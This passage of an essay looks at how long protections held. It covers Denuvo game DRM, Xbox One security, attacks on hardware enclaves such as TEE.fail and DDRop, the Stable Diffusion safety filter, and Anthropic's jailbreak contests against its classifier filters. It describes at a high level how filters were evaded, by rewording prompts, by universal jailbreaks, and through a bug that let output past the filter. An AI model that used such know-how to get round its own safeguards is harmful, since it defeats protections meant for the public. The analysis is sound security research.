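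Nobody could say what the delays won by BD+ were worth in sales, but William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, has estimated the effect of Denuvo. His sample was 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. In a passage quoted by TweakTown, Volckmann treated the date a game was cracked as more or less random. If that is right, he could compare the revenue of cracked games with that of similar uncracked games, week by week, and attribute the difference to piracy.

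Publishers keep their sales figures private, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 per cent of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost it about 5 per cent. heise online's *Games* gives an average loss of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent over the first twelve weeks. After that, games earned so little that a crack made almost no difference. Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo at minimal cost, and might gain customers who dislike it.

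These figures support Denuvo's claim about early sales, but they are reliable only if the timing of cracks is random. Crackers choose their targets, and if they start with popular games or games whose publishers used the protection carelessly, the early-cracked games differ from the rest in ways that also affect sales. Reviews and player counts are also only a rough substitute for revenue. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the comparison leaves out sales lost to customers who refuse to buy any game with it, and the fees publishers pay. The study is better evidence that an early crack hurts a protected game's sales than that a publisher should buy the protection.

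Denuvo's long period of success ended in the winter of 2025 to 2026. In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a program that runs underneath Windows and intercepts Denuvo's checks, leaving the game mostly unaltered. Others soon applied the idea to new releases. Tom's Hardware reports that Resident Evil Requiem's protection was bypassed within an hour and that pirated copies of Crimson Desert were circulating on launch day. According to TechSpot, a group called DenuvOwO was soon publishing bypasses for tens of games a day. Techopedia (2026) later reported that LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight was also bypassed within hours of its release.

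To use these bypasses, people had to turn off important Windows security features and give a pirate group's software complete control of the computer. Tom's Hardware therefore distinguishes a bypass from a proper crack, which removes the protection from the game and needs none of this. The distinction affects how long Denuvo's protection can be said to have lasted. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End* reports that the first full crack of a 2026 title, by voices38, took just over a month. A publisher who believes that few customers would run the riskier bypass could say that Denuvo still protected the game for some of the weeks that matter. There doesn't seem to be good evidence yet of how many people ran it.

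Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, responded that the company was working on updated versions for the affected games and that these would not slow the games down, according to The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken*. Kirigiri, who releases bypasses, argued that Denuvo would never be able to detect them properly, because Denuvo runs as an ordinary application and the bypass sits below Windows. That is also an absolute claim, and it needs as much evidence as one from a vendor.

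In September 2026 Denuvo also sued voices38, whose real identity it did not know, in California under the DMCA's ban on circumvention, over cracks for 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, believed it was the company's first suit against a cracker in a US court, and noted that voices38 had released several more cracks that were not among the 26. Later that month DenuvOwO, which was not the named defendant, announced that it was closing. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, links the closure to Irdeto's attempt to have the court identify voices38. Others continued to release cracks, according to Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*. Still, the threat of being identified had shut down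 a prolific supplier of bypasses, which no update from Irdeto had yet done.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One console went on sale in November 2013, and its hardware defences held for a little over 12 years, until March 2026 (some reports round this up to 13 years). In a talk titled *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Xbox engineer Tony Chen said that makers had designed almost every console since the first Atari to prevent piracy, and that people had successfully modified every one of them (Chen, 2019). He said this trend had ended, because the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both gone nearly six years without a crack that allowed piracy or cheating.

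Chen's team had planned for an attacker who owned the machine. A summary of the talk in 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares the job to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory. A console has to protect its games from its owner, while PC security usually protects the owner from outsiders. Microsoft therefore had AMD build a custom main chip and treated everything outside it as untrustworthy, including the hard drive and working memory. In his slides *Hardening With Hardware*, Weston (2018), Microsoft's director of operating-system security, recalled the company's old rule that a computer no longer belongs to you once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and then wrote "We aspire to do more".

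Updates could replace most of the console's software. According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected each layer separately and changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker read or run the next. The exception was the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs when it starts. It is burned into the silicon at the factory, and no update can change it. Microsoft kept it small (about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*) and added countermeasures against physical interference.

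The boot ROM eventually failed. At the RE//verse conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack that briefly disturbs the chip's power supply at precise moments. It gave him control of everything the console loads afterwards. He had to develop his own tools for observing the chip and restart it between a hundred thousand and several million times. The attack works on early models of the console, and Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026) notes that a software update could not stop it.

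The break looks genuine. Gaasedelen explained it in an hour-long technical talk, Semiconductor Engineering described it step by step, and Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) called it an impressive feat. But it is a demonstration, far from a product that owners could buy. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls it impractical for widespread use, and most development teams would be unable to repeat it, according to Semiconductor Engineering. By 2026 the console was also two hardware generations old, counting the later Xbox One models and their successors, so the defences had lasted for most of its commercial life.

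Headlines about the break called the console "unhackable", including 3DTested's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026). Microsoft's engineers had been more careful. Chen's remark that the trend had ended was the closest they came to a prediction, and the console's security then held for more than another six years.

Some of the credit belongs to business decisions. Microsoft offered a developer mode in which owners could run their own programs, including emulators of older consoles, so hobbyists did not have to break the security to do so. Many of the console's games were also available on PC, where they were easier to pirate. The Xbox One also sold less well than its main rival. Semiconductor Engineering reports that owners eventually modified other consoles of the same era, but this doesn't establish whether Microsoft's design was better or more people wanted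 to get into the others.

### Why days in one case and years in another

Incentive clearly mattered. An RTX 3060 owner could make money from the first day, while someone who spent years on the Xbox One would mostly earn the respect of other researchers. But incentive doesn't explain why Denuvo's holding times fell from months to hours, because people wanted free copies of new games just as much in 2022 as in 2026. They fell because more people became able to crack it. For five years only about two people could, until MKDev published a documented method that many others could apply. A protection that has lasted because few people have the skill to attack it can lose that advantage very suddenly, without any sign in its earlier holding time.

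Fixing a safeguard mainly protected the products a company sold next. Nvidia put a better limiter on new cards but could not recall the old driver. Denuvo can ship a new version with the next game, but customers who already have a working pirated copy of the last one have no reason to give it up. Microsoft could replace everything in a console it had already sold except the boot ROM, and it seems to have put its greatest effort there. This was sensible, because a mistake in the boot ROM would have been permanent.

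Hardware alone did not make the difference, because the RTX 3060 also checked signatures and nobody had to defeat that check to bypass the limiter. A chip can verify who signed a piece of software, but not whether the signer meant to release it, so the limiter was only as reliable as Nvidia's procedure for publishing drivers. Chips that protect data in data centres depend on their makers in much the same way.

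Researchers pay less attention to ordinary mistakes of this kind than to exotic attacks. In *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) reviewed attacks on circuit boards, including the "modchips" that people fit to games consoles to defeat copy protection. They traced the attacks to implementation errors and poor security architecture, and complained that recent papers on detecting tampered boards rarely discuss either. NetAlert's filter had an architectural weakness because it relied on families to keep administrator rights away from their children. Nvidia's failure was simpler. Driver 470.05 lacked the limiter, and an employee would have seen this by running an Ethereum miner on an RTX 3060 for a few minutes before the company published the driver.

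## Secure enclaves, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) for ordinary processors. Like the Xbox One's designers, Intel wanted a chip that could keep secrets from whoever had the machine. SGX was meant to let people run a program on somebody else's computer without the owner being able to look inside it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel, AMD and Nvidia now sell this kind of protection mainly for cloud data centres, under the name confidential computing.

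### How an enclave works

A cloud company uses a program called a hypervisor to divide each machine among its customers. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor can normally read and change anything in those virtual machines, and so can a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that cloud companies' usual responses to this risk, such as background checks and access audits, do not change the machine itself.

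An enclave prevents the hypervisor from reading a customer's protected data. The processor checks every attempt to access the protected memory and blocks those from outside the enclave, although the hypervisor still decides when the customer's program runs and can shut it down. The processor also encrypts protected data before it leaves the chip, so the data is unreadable in the memory modules and on the wires leading to them. In AMD's design, a small separate processor on the same chip generates the encryption keys, and the hypervisor never receives them. SGX protects part of a single application. Two later designs, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into one with little rewriting.

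Attestation lets a remote customer check the chip and the code it has loaded before trusting the machine. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The customer verifies the signature against the maker's certificates, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and sends passwords or data only if both checks pass. A valid report identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. The report also doesn't show who has the machine or where it is. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues criticized this omission in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* in June 2025, a few months before it became a serious problem.

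Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a protected mode of their own. In this mode, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The two encrypt the data that passes between them, and each provides its own attestation.

### What the makers promised

Neither Intel nor AMD promised absolute security. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) told readers to treat each feature as "a goal that AMD strived to achieve", not a guarantee. Intel (2026) wrote in a technical paper on memory encryption, "No product or component can be absolutely secure." Companies put such disclaimers in most product documents, so their threat models are more informative.

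AMD's main claim for SEV-SNP is that a malicious hypervisor can't read a protected virtual machine's memory or change it unnoticed. According to Asad and colleagues, the claim does not cover bugs in the customer's own software or side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak from shared parts of the processor. Nor does it cover invasive physical attacks on a running machine, including devices attached to the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory. Customers must also trust AMD's firmware and its handling of keys. In slides presented for AMD, Singh claims physical protection only against "offline" attacks, such as recovering data from memory chips after the power goes off, but also recommends SEV-SNP for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted".

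Intel claimed more in its white paper on TDX. It said that TDX helps remove customers' need to trust the cloud's operators and keeps data secure from "many hardware-based attacks". It claimed some defence against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including capturing and modifying the contents. It clearly excluded physical replay, in which an attacker gets the processor to accept old data as current.

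Intel designed the first version of SGX, on desktop and laptop chips, to withstand people who read or tampered with the memory bus, and its encryption changed with every write. When Intel moved SGX to servers, it gave up part of this protection to cover far more memory, up to a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. Intel kept the name, so a customer who remembered the original promise could easily have missed the change.

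Nvidia sells its GPU mode as a way to protect data and AI models from the machine's operator. That protection depends on a virtual machine running under TDX or SEV-SNP, so it can't be stronger than the processor's own security.

### Breaks that needed only software

Researchers announced Foreshadow in August 2018, when SGX was about three years old. Using only code running on the machine, they read enclave contents and extracted attestation keys. Intel issued updates and replaced the keys. In August 2023, Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, published Downfall, which could also take data from SGX enclaves using only software, and Intel again issued updates. CacheWarp followed in November 2023, less than three years after the first SEV-SNP chips. It let a malicious hypervisor undo a protected virtual machine's latest changes to memory, which was enough to break into it. AMD fixed its third-generation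 server chips but not the two earlier generations, which used older versions of SEV that AMD had never promised would protect memory from alteration.

The attackers in these cases did only what the makers had said an attacker might do, so the makers' claims about those chips were false until the updates arrived. Intel and AMD had at least planned for such flaws by including a machine's firmware version in its attestation report, so a customer can refuse to use a machine that lacks the latest fix.

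In May 2026 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) undermined that arrangement on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips. The researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone who has the secret can sign a report for firmware that the machine is not running. The secret comes from fuses that AMD sets in the factory, so presumably no update can replace one that has leaked. In September XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack that needs only control of the hypervisor and can read and change SEV-SNP memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL*, which AMD catalogued as CVE-2026-40671, also lets privileged software extract data from SEV-SNP virtual machines. Makers can usually repair flaws like these last two with new firmware or microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, but every data centre then has to install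 it.

### Breaks that needed access to the machine

For years, physical attacks on enclaves seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the memory bus could learn which addresses an enclave was using. The paper put the cost of the set-up at about $170,000, but later attacks showed that far less was enough.

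BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size, which let an attacker tamper with SEV-SNP's protected memory. In *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD rated the severity as medium and said an attacker would need physical access, administrator rights on a machine with non-compliant memory, or control over the machine's start-up software. SecurityWeek noted that some manufacturers left their modules unlocked, so an attacker might not need physical access. AMD fixed the flaw with firmware that checks the memory at start-up.

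Battering RAM got past that check in September 2025. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, announced that they had extracted protected data from both Intel and AMD servers by placing a circuit board costing less than 50 euros between processor and memory. It said that the weakness was in the hardware and would be hard to fix. AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigations. WireTap, released at the same time, extracted attestation keys from an SGX server for under $1,000. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that these keys would let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while reading customers' data.

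### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, so newer servers might still have been safe. On 28 October 2025, a team led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR4's successor, DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hobbyists could build from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The device sits between a memory module and the processor and records the encrypted traffic. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, as the machine's operator already does.

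The attack reached nearly all the server enclaves then on sale. *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. The attack also worked on AMD's then-current Zen 5 server chips, even with a feature turned on that AMD had added to stop hypervisors from studying encrypted memory. That feature did not protect against someone physically intercepting the traffic between the processor and memory.

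Recording encrypted traffic is useful because server enclaves use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can recognise repeats and use them to work out secrets. On AMD's chips, the team extracted a signing key from an application running in a protected virtual machine. On Intel's, they extracted a more valuable key, the one a machine uses to prove that it is genuine, from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign an attestation for any code on any computer, including one with no enclave.

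The forged Intel reports also defeated the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, although no Nvidia chip had failed. A customer relies on the protected virtual machine to verify the GPU attached to it. Chuang and colleagues faked the virtual machine and presented a real attestation from a GPU in a different computer. Two applications they ran this way, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's check without any enclave protection. Nvidia's signature was genuine, as it was on the driver that unlocked the RTX 3060, but it didn't prove that the GPU was attached to the customer's virtual machine.

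Intel told the team that microcode updates could not change the encryption on existing chips, so the weakness will last as long as the chips do. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX, but the switch alone won't fix the weakness, because today's TDX encrypts memory the same way. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory, and said that protecting programs in software would probably be expensive.

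TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so, which made it easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a board that works at full speed, costs $159 in parts and can be installed in minutes. The board discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The attack affects SEV-SNP and both of Intel's server enclaves. On TDX, the team read another customer's memory and gave a backdoored virtual machine the attestation of a trusted one. TDX's optional stronger mode would prevent the memory reading but not the false attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that these designs can't tell whether data is current because the makers left out that check to cover a server's large memory.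 Adding it to the hardware would presumably require new chips.

### The reply that physical attacks are out of scope

On the day TEE.fail appeared, Intel announced that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about such physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and it referred readers to the threat model in its white paper.

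AMD's reply is accurate. Its threat model had been public for more than five years, so TEE.fail shows an important limit of SEV-SNP without refuting AMD's claim about it. Asad and colleagues write that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. The attacks do confirm that the hardware can't resist them, but whether a customer can safely ignore them is a separate question that depends partly on cost. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services had reassured users that physical attacks required expensive equipment and carefully controlled laboratories. That reassurance sounded reasonable when the published cost of an attack was about $170,000, but it no longer does now that the cost has fallen to $159.

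Intel's position is weaker, because its white paper had listed capturing memory contents among the attacks that TDX helps to resist, which is how TEE.fail works. Intel could answer that it promised help only against "limited forms" of attack, and that encryption does stop people from reading what they capture. Even so, a customer who read that passage could reasonably have expected more than TDX delivered. Intel has a stronger defence on DDRop, which is a form of physical replay, because the white paper had excluded such attacks.

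The critics mostly accept that the exclusion was published, but they object to excluding physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers buy an enclave because they don't want to trust the company that runs the machine, and that company can open the case at any time. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the same company usually hosts the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The design is therefore usually meant to protect customers from a company's hypervisor while assuming that the same company won't attack the hardware.

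Excluding physical attacks matters little to a customer who is worried about hackers, other customers or an administrator working remotely. An intruder from the internet cannot touch the machines, and far fewer people at a cloud company can reach a particular machine than can log in to a hypervisor. Large data centres also have guards, cameras and biometric locks. The exclusion matters much more to a customer who is worried about the company itself, or about a government that can give the company orders. De Meulemeester and colleagues add contractors with access to the racks, and people who tamper with a machine before it is delivered. Such tampering is hard to fit into the threat model as Asad and colleagues describe it, because they class technicians who can touch a switched-off machine as untrusted, and somebody could fit a board while the power is off and use it once the machine is running.

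*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* is an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025, as calling it a bad idea to remove the host from the trust boundary at all. Glaze thinks the real benefit is that handing over customers' data under compulsion becomes too expensive, which is a useful promise but a much smaller one than most customers have heard.

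The makers' reply that physical attacks are out of scope does not apply to Foreshadow, CacheWarp and Mior, which needed only software. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. Several software attacks therefore showed the makers' claims to be wrong, while the physical attacks did not, although Intel's wording leaves some doubt about that.

### How the limit got lost

People who repeated Richard Doherty's forecast for BD+ dropped the word "likely", and people who repeated claims about enclaves similarly dropped the exclusions. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, opens by saying that TDX protects virtual machines "from the host and physical attacks", without limiting the kind of physical attack. The software vendor enclaive told customers that TDX protects against memory probing, which is roughly how TEE.fail works. In its documentation,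 morphisms said that AMD's SEV protects "against physical system access".

The makers share the blame. A reader of Singh's slides would have to notice the word "offline" to realise that "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted" excluded a host that used a circuit board to attack the hardware. Another set of AMD slides, on attestation, is headed "Threat Model – Untrusted Cloud Provider". Both phrases are defensible if the reader already knows that AMD means the provider's software.

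Some blockchain projects built whole systems on the wider version of the claim. They let anyone in the world join as an operator if their machine could produce a valid attestation. The operator was then a stranger with the machine at home, the situation the makers had excluded. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator on BuilderNet, a service that uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month, could have read other people's transactions and traded ahead of them without detection. On Secret Network, which promises confidential contracts, they obtained the master key that all the operators' enclaves shared. The Ritual engineer's essay notes that the BuilderNet demonstration used a non-production machine.

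*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) appeared in July 2026, nine months after TEE.fail, in which Chuang and colleagues forged attestation signatures on TDX. Its threat model gives the attacker full physical control of the host machine but still assumes that the attacker cannot forge those signatures. Before that attack, in June 2025, Rezabek and colleagues had written that users could not judge the risk of physical attack without knowing whose building the machine was in, and had proposed adding the provider's identity to the attestation.

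### What services did next

Many of the affected projects have since adopted something like that proposal. Chuang and colleagues report that enclave services seem to have moved towards checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and that some go further and accept only listed processors in places they know to be secure. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls the general aim "data centre execution assurance". *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it runs, so customers can decide whether to trust the organisation as well as the chip.

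The large cloud companies differ in how well they support proof that a machine is running in their cloud, according to the Ritual engineer. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a protected virtual machine is running there. Google did not do so for TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines when the essay appeared, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a computer at home and produce an identical-looking attestation. Amazon's Nitro system gives the simplest proof that a program is running at Amazon, but it doesn't encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's designs do and offers no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access. Intel has published a standard way for any hosting company to sign for its processors, though the tools had not been released by then.

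All these measures deal with strangers who run machines at home, but they require customers to trust a data centre's operator, and the main reason for using an enclave was to reduce the need for that trust. Customers at least learn which company they have to trust, and can ask about its guards and legal obligations. Adding more operators helps a service detect false results, because one honest operator can expose the others, but it also makes secrets less safe, because they can leak from any operator that holds a copy.

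### Running AI models in enclaves

Several companies use enclaves so that people can send private material to an AI model without the company reading it. Unmitigated Risk, a blog whose author supports the technology, describes two such services: Confer, by Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple publishes a record of every version of the software it runs, and users' devices send data only to machines whose attestation matches the record. Rezabek and colleagues note that Apple also has its hardware inspected and uses sensors to detect anyone opening the machines. Apple therefore does not rely on the chip alone to withstand a physical attack.

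Attestation can also fail without any attack on the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects a customer to an enclave. An attacker could let the customer check a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Private Processing, which Meta uses to run AI features on WhatsApp messages.

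Other developers want an enclave to protect the model from the person who has the machine. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (October 2026) describes a system in which the developer sends an encrypted model to a device outside the data centre, which decrypts it only inside an enclave. The threat model is careful and excludes TEE.fail and Battering RAM by name. But a device in a shop, a factory or a home has none of a data centre's guards, and its owner may be the person most interested in copying the model. A developer who released a model this way, hoping to keep control of its weights, would have some protection against the owner's software but very little if the owner opened the case.

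## Filters on AI systems, 2022 to 2026

To prevent tampering, a developer can keep an AI model on its own servers and let customers send it text over the internet. Customers then have neither the model nor the machine it runs on, so the developer starts from a much stronger position than a maker of discs or games consoles. People can still try to use prompts to get forbidden answers from the model, and content filters are one of the main defences against that.

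### How a filter works

A chatbot's first safeguard is its own training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. Inputs called jailbreaks can get the model to answer anyway, so some developers add a filter. The filter is usually another AI model, called a classifier, which scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a set threshold. An input filter scores the user's question, and an output filter scores the answer. Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output filter has to judge unfinished text and, if necessary, cut the answer off partway.

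A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. A filter that blocked everything would be impossible to bypass but useless. A claim about a filter's strength therefore means little unless it comes with the share of ordinary traffic the filter blocks.

When the filter runs on the developer's server, a user can't skip it or read its code, and learns little from a failed attempt except that the filter blocked it. The developer can repair the filter, ban accounts, and give trusted customers a looser version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model under two names. The public gets Fable, with strict safeguards on biology and hacking, while vetted organisations can get Mythos, with some of those safeguards relaxed. The developer of a downloadable model can't do any of this with a filter that ships with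 it.

### Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, to the public on 22 August 2022. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found that the model's developers had added a safety filter only three days earlier. An initial release to researchers had no filter.

The filter checked finished pictures. A second model, OpenAI's CLIP, turned each picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The filter compared this list with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept, and blacked out the picture if its list was too close to any of them. The filter was stricter with pictures that resembled any of three further concepts, all depictions of children.

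The developers published the code but not the words behind the 17 concepts. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of them exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter let through violence and gore, including violence against children. Simply rewording a request also got sexual pictures past the filter, about half the time in one case. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit.

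When the researchers reported this, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the list to spare users the explicit words. They don't seem to have claimed that users could not remove the filter, a claim that would have been clearly false. Anyone who ran the model at home could leave out the step that checked the pictures without having to break anything, so the filter's holding time against those users was zero.

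The filter could still help people who wanted it, such as a business that ran Stable Diffusion on its own server and sold pictures to the public. Its customers could not turn the filter off. The secrecy hurt these businesses most, because the developers had not told them that the filter ignored violence. Rando and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs in arguing that developers should document their filters openly. They also thought removing unwanted pictures from the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any filter on the output.

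### How Anthropic trained its filters

Anthropic announced its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid helping someone purify restricted ones.

Real examples of people seeking help with such weapons are presumably scarce, so Anthropic generated its own. It used a version of its model without safety training to write both permitted and prohibited questions and answers. The company then had these translated, reworded and recast in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. It trained the input and output filters on this material, adding harmless questions from contractors to teach the filters what not to block. Anthropic regards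 flexibility as a main advantage of the method, because it can edit the rules and generate new examples when a new danger appears.

### The private test and the automated test

In the private test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The test was demanding in some respects, because Anthropic chose the participants from 800 applicants, told them how the system was built and usually let them resubmit after learning which answers had passed. The "more than 3,000" hours in its announcement is the bottom of the likely range, and its best estimate was 4,720. Participants submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine got more than six. The company paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

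However, the prototype they attacked would have refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, a rate Anthropic acknowledged was impractical.

One participant had also seemed to succeed completely. Anthropic found that a programming error had let up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) through after the output filter flagged an answer, and it did not count the report against the filter. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the participant did get blocked answers from the running system. Nvidia's driver was similar, in that the protection itself worked but the company's handling of it let people bypass it. Anthropic later wrote that infrastructure bugs "can create effective jailbreaks".

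Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Press reports gave these figures alongside the 3,000 hours of failed attacks, but those attacks were on the earlier version. The newer version had faced only a fixed list of attacks, with no human adjusting them after each failure.

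### The public demonstration

The week-long public contest of February 2025 set eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic counted more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. The Decoder (2025) reported that on 9 February Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four entrants eventually passed, and Anthropic later judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

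The contest was easier than a real attack in one important way, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone making a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. The music industry's SDMI challenge in 2000 had made the opposite mistake by withholding tools that real attackers would have had.

The result that week was consistent with what Anthropic had claimed. The company had said in its announcement that the filters "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". It also claimed that the few jailbreaks that got through would take far more effort to find.

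Critics objected more to what the company chose to measure. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that the private test looked only for a single jailbreak that worked on every question. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps".

Anthropic made this choice because it is mainly worried about people without expertise, who would need help at many stages of making a weapon and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In its paper's example, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so someone who needs ten would get all of them only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6 to the power of ten). Anthropic acknowledges that this calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. The calculation also doesn't apply to a chemist who is stuck on a single step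 and may need only one answer, so Willison's objection is strong wherever the attacker already has some skill.

### The second generation

In May 2025, Anthropic opened another contest, by invitation only, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it had not yet released (Anthropic 2025). In January 2026, it published a paper comparing four filter designs that testers had attacked in similar contests. Testers again had eight questions, and the company called a jailbreak high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

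| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Those that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation, separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
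| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first design's output filter checked answers without the question, so an answer in disguised language might look innocent. The second design fixed this by checking both sides of the conversation, but it needed more computing power. The final version reduced that need with a probe, a very small classifier that checks the model's internal calculations while the model writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a stronger filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model, down from 23.7 per cent.

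The new filter is clearly cheaper to run, but its other improvements are smaller than they first appear. The announcement reported an 87 per cent fall in refusals by comparing the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. The new paper's own comparison shows a fall of about a third from the first-generation filter, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

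The evidence on security is also thin. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak. If it had been no stronger than the two-stage design, they would have expected to find between one and two in the same number of attempts, so the contest can't show that it was stronger. Universal jailbreaks may also exist even if a contest finds none. The contest for the two-stage design produced none, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the contest found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

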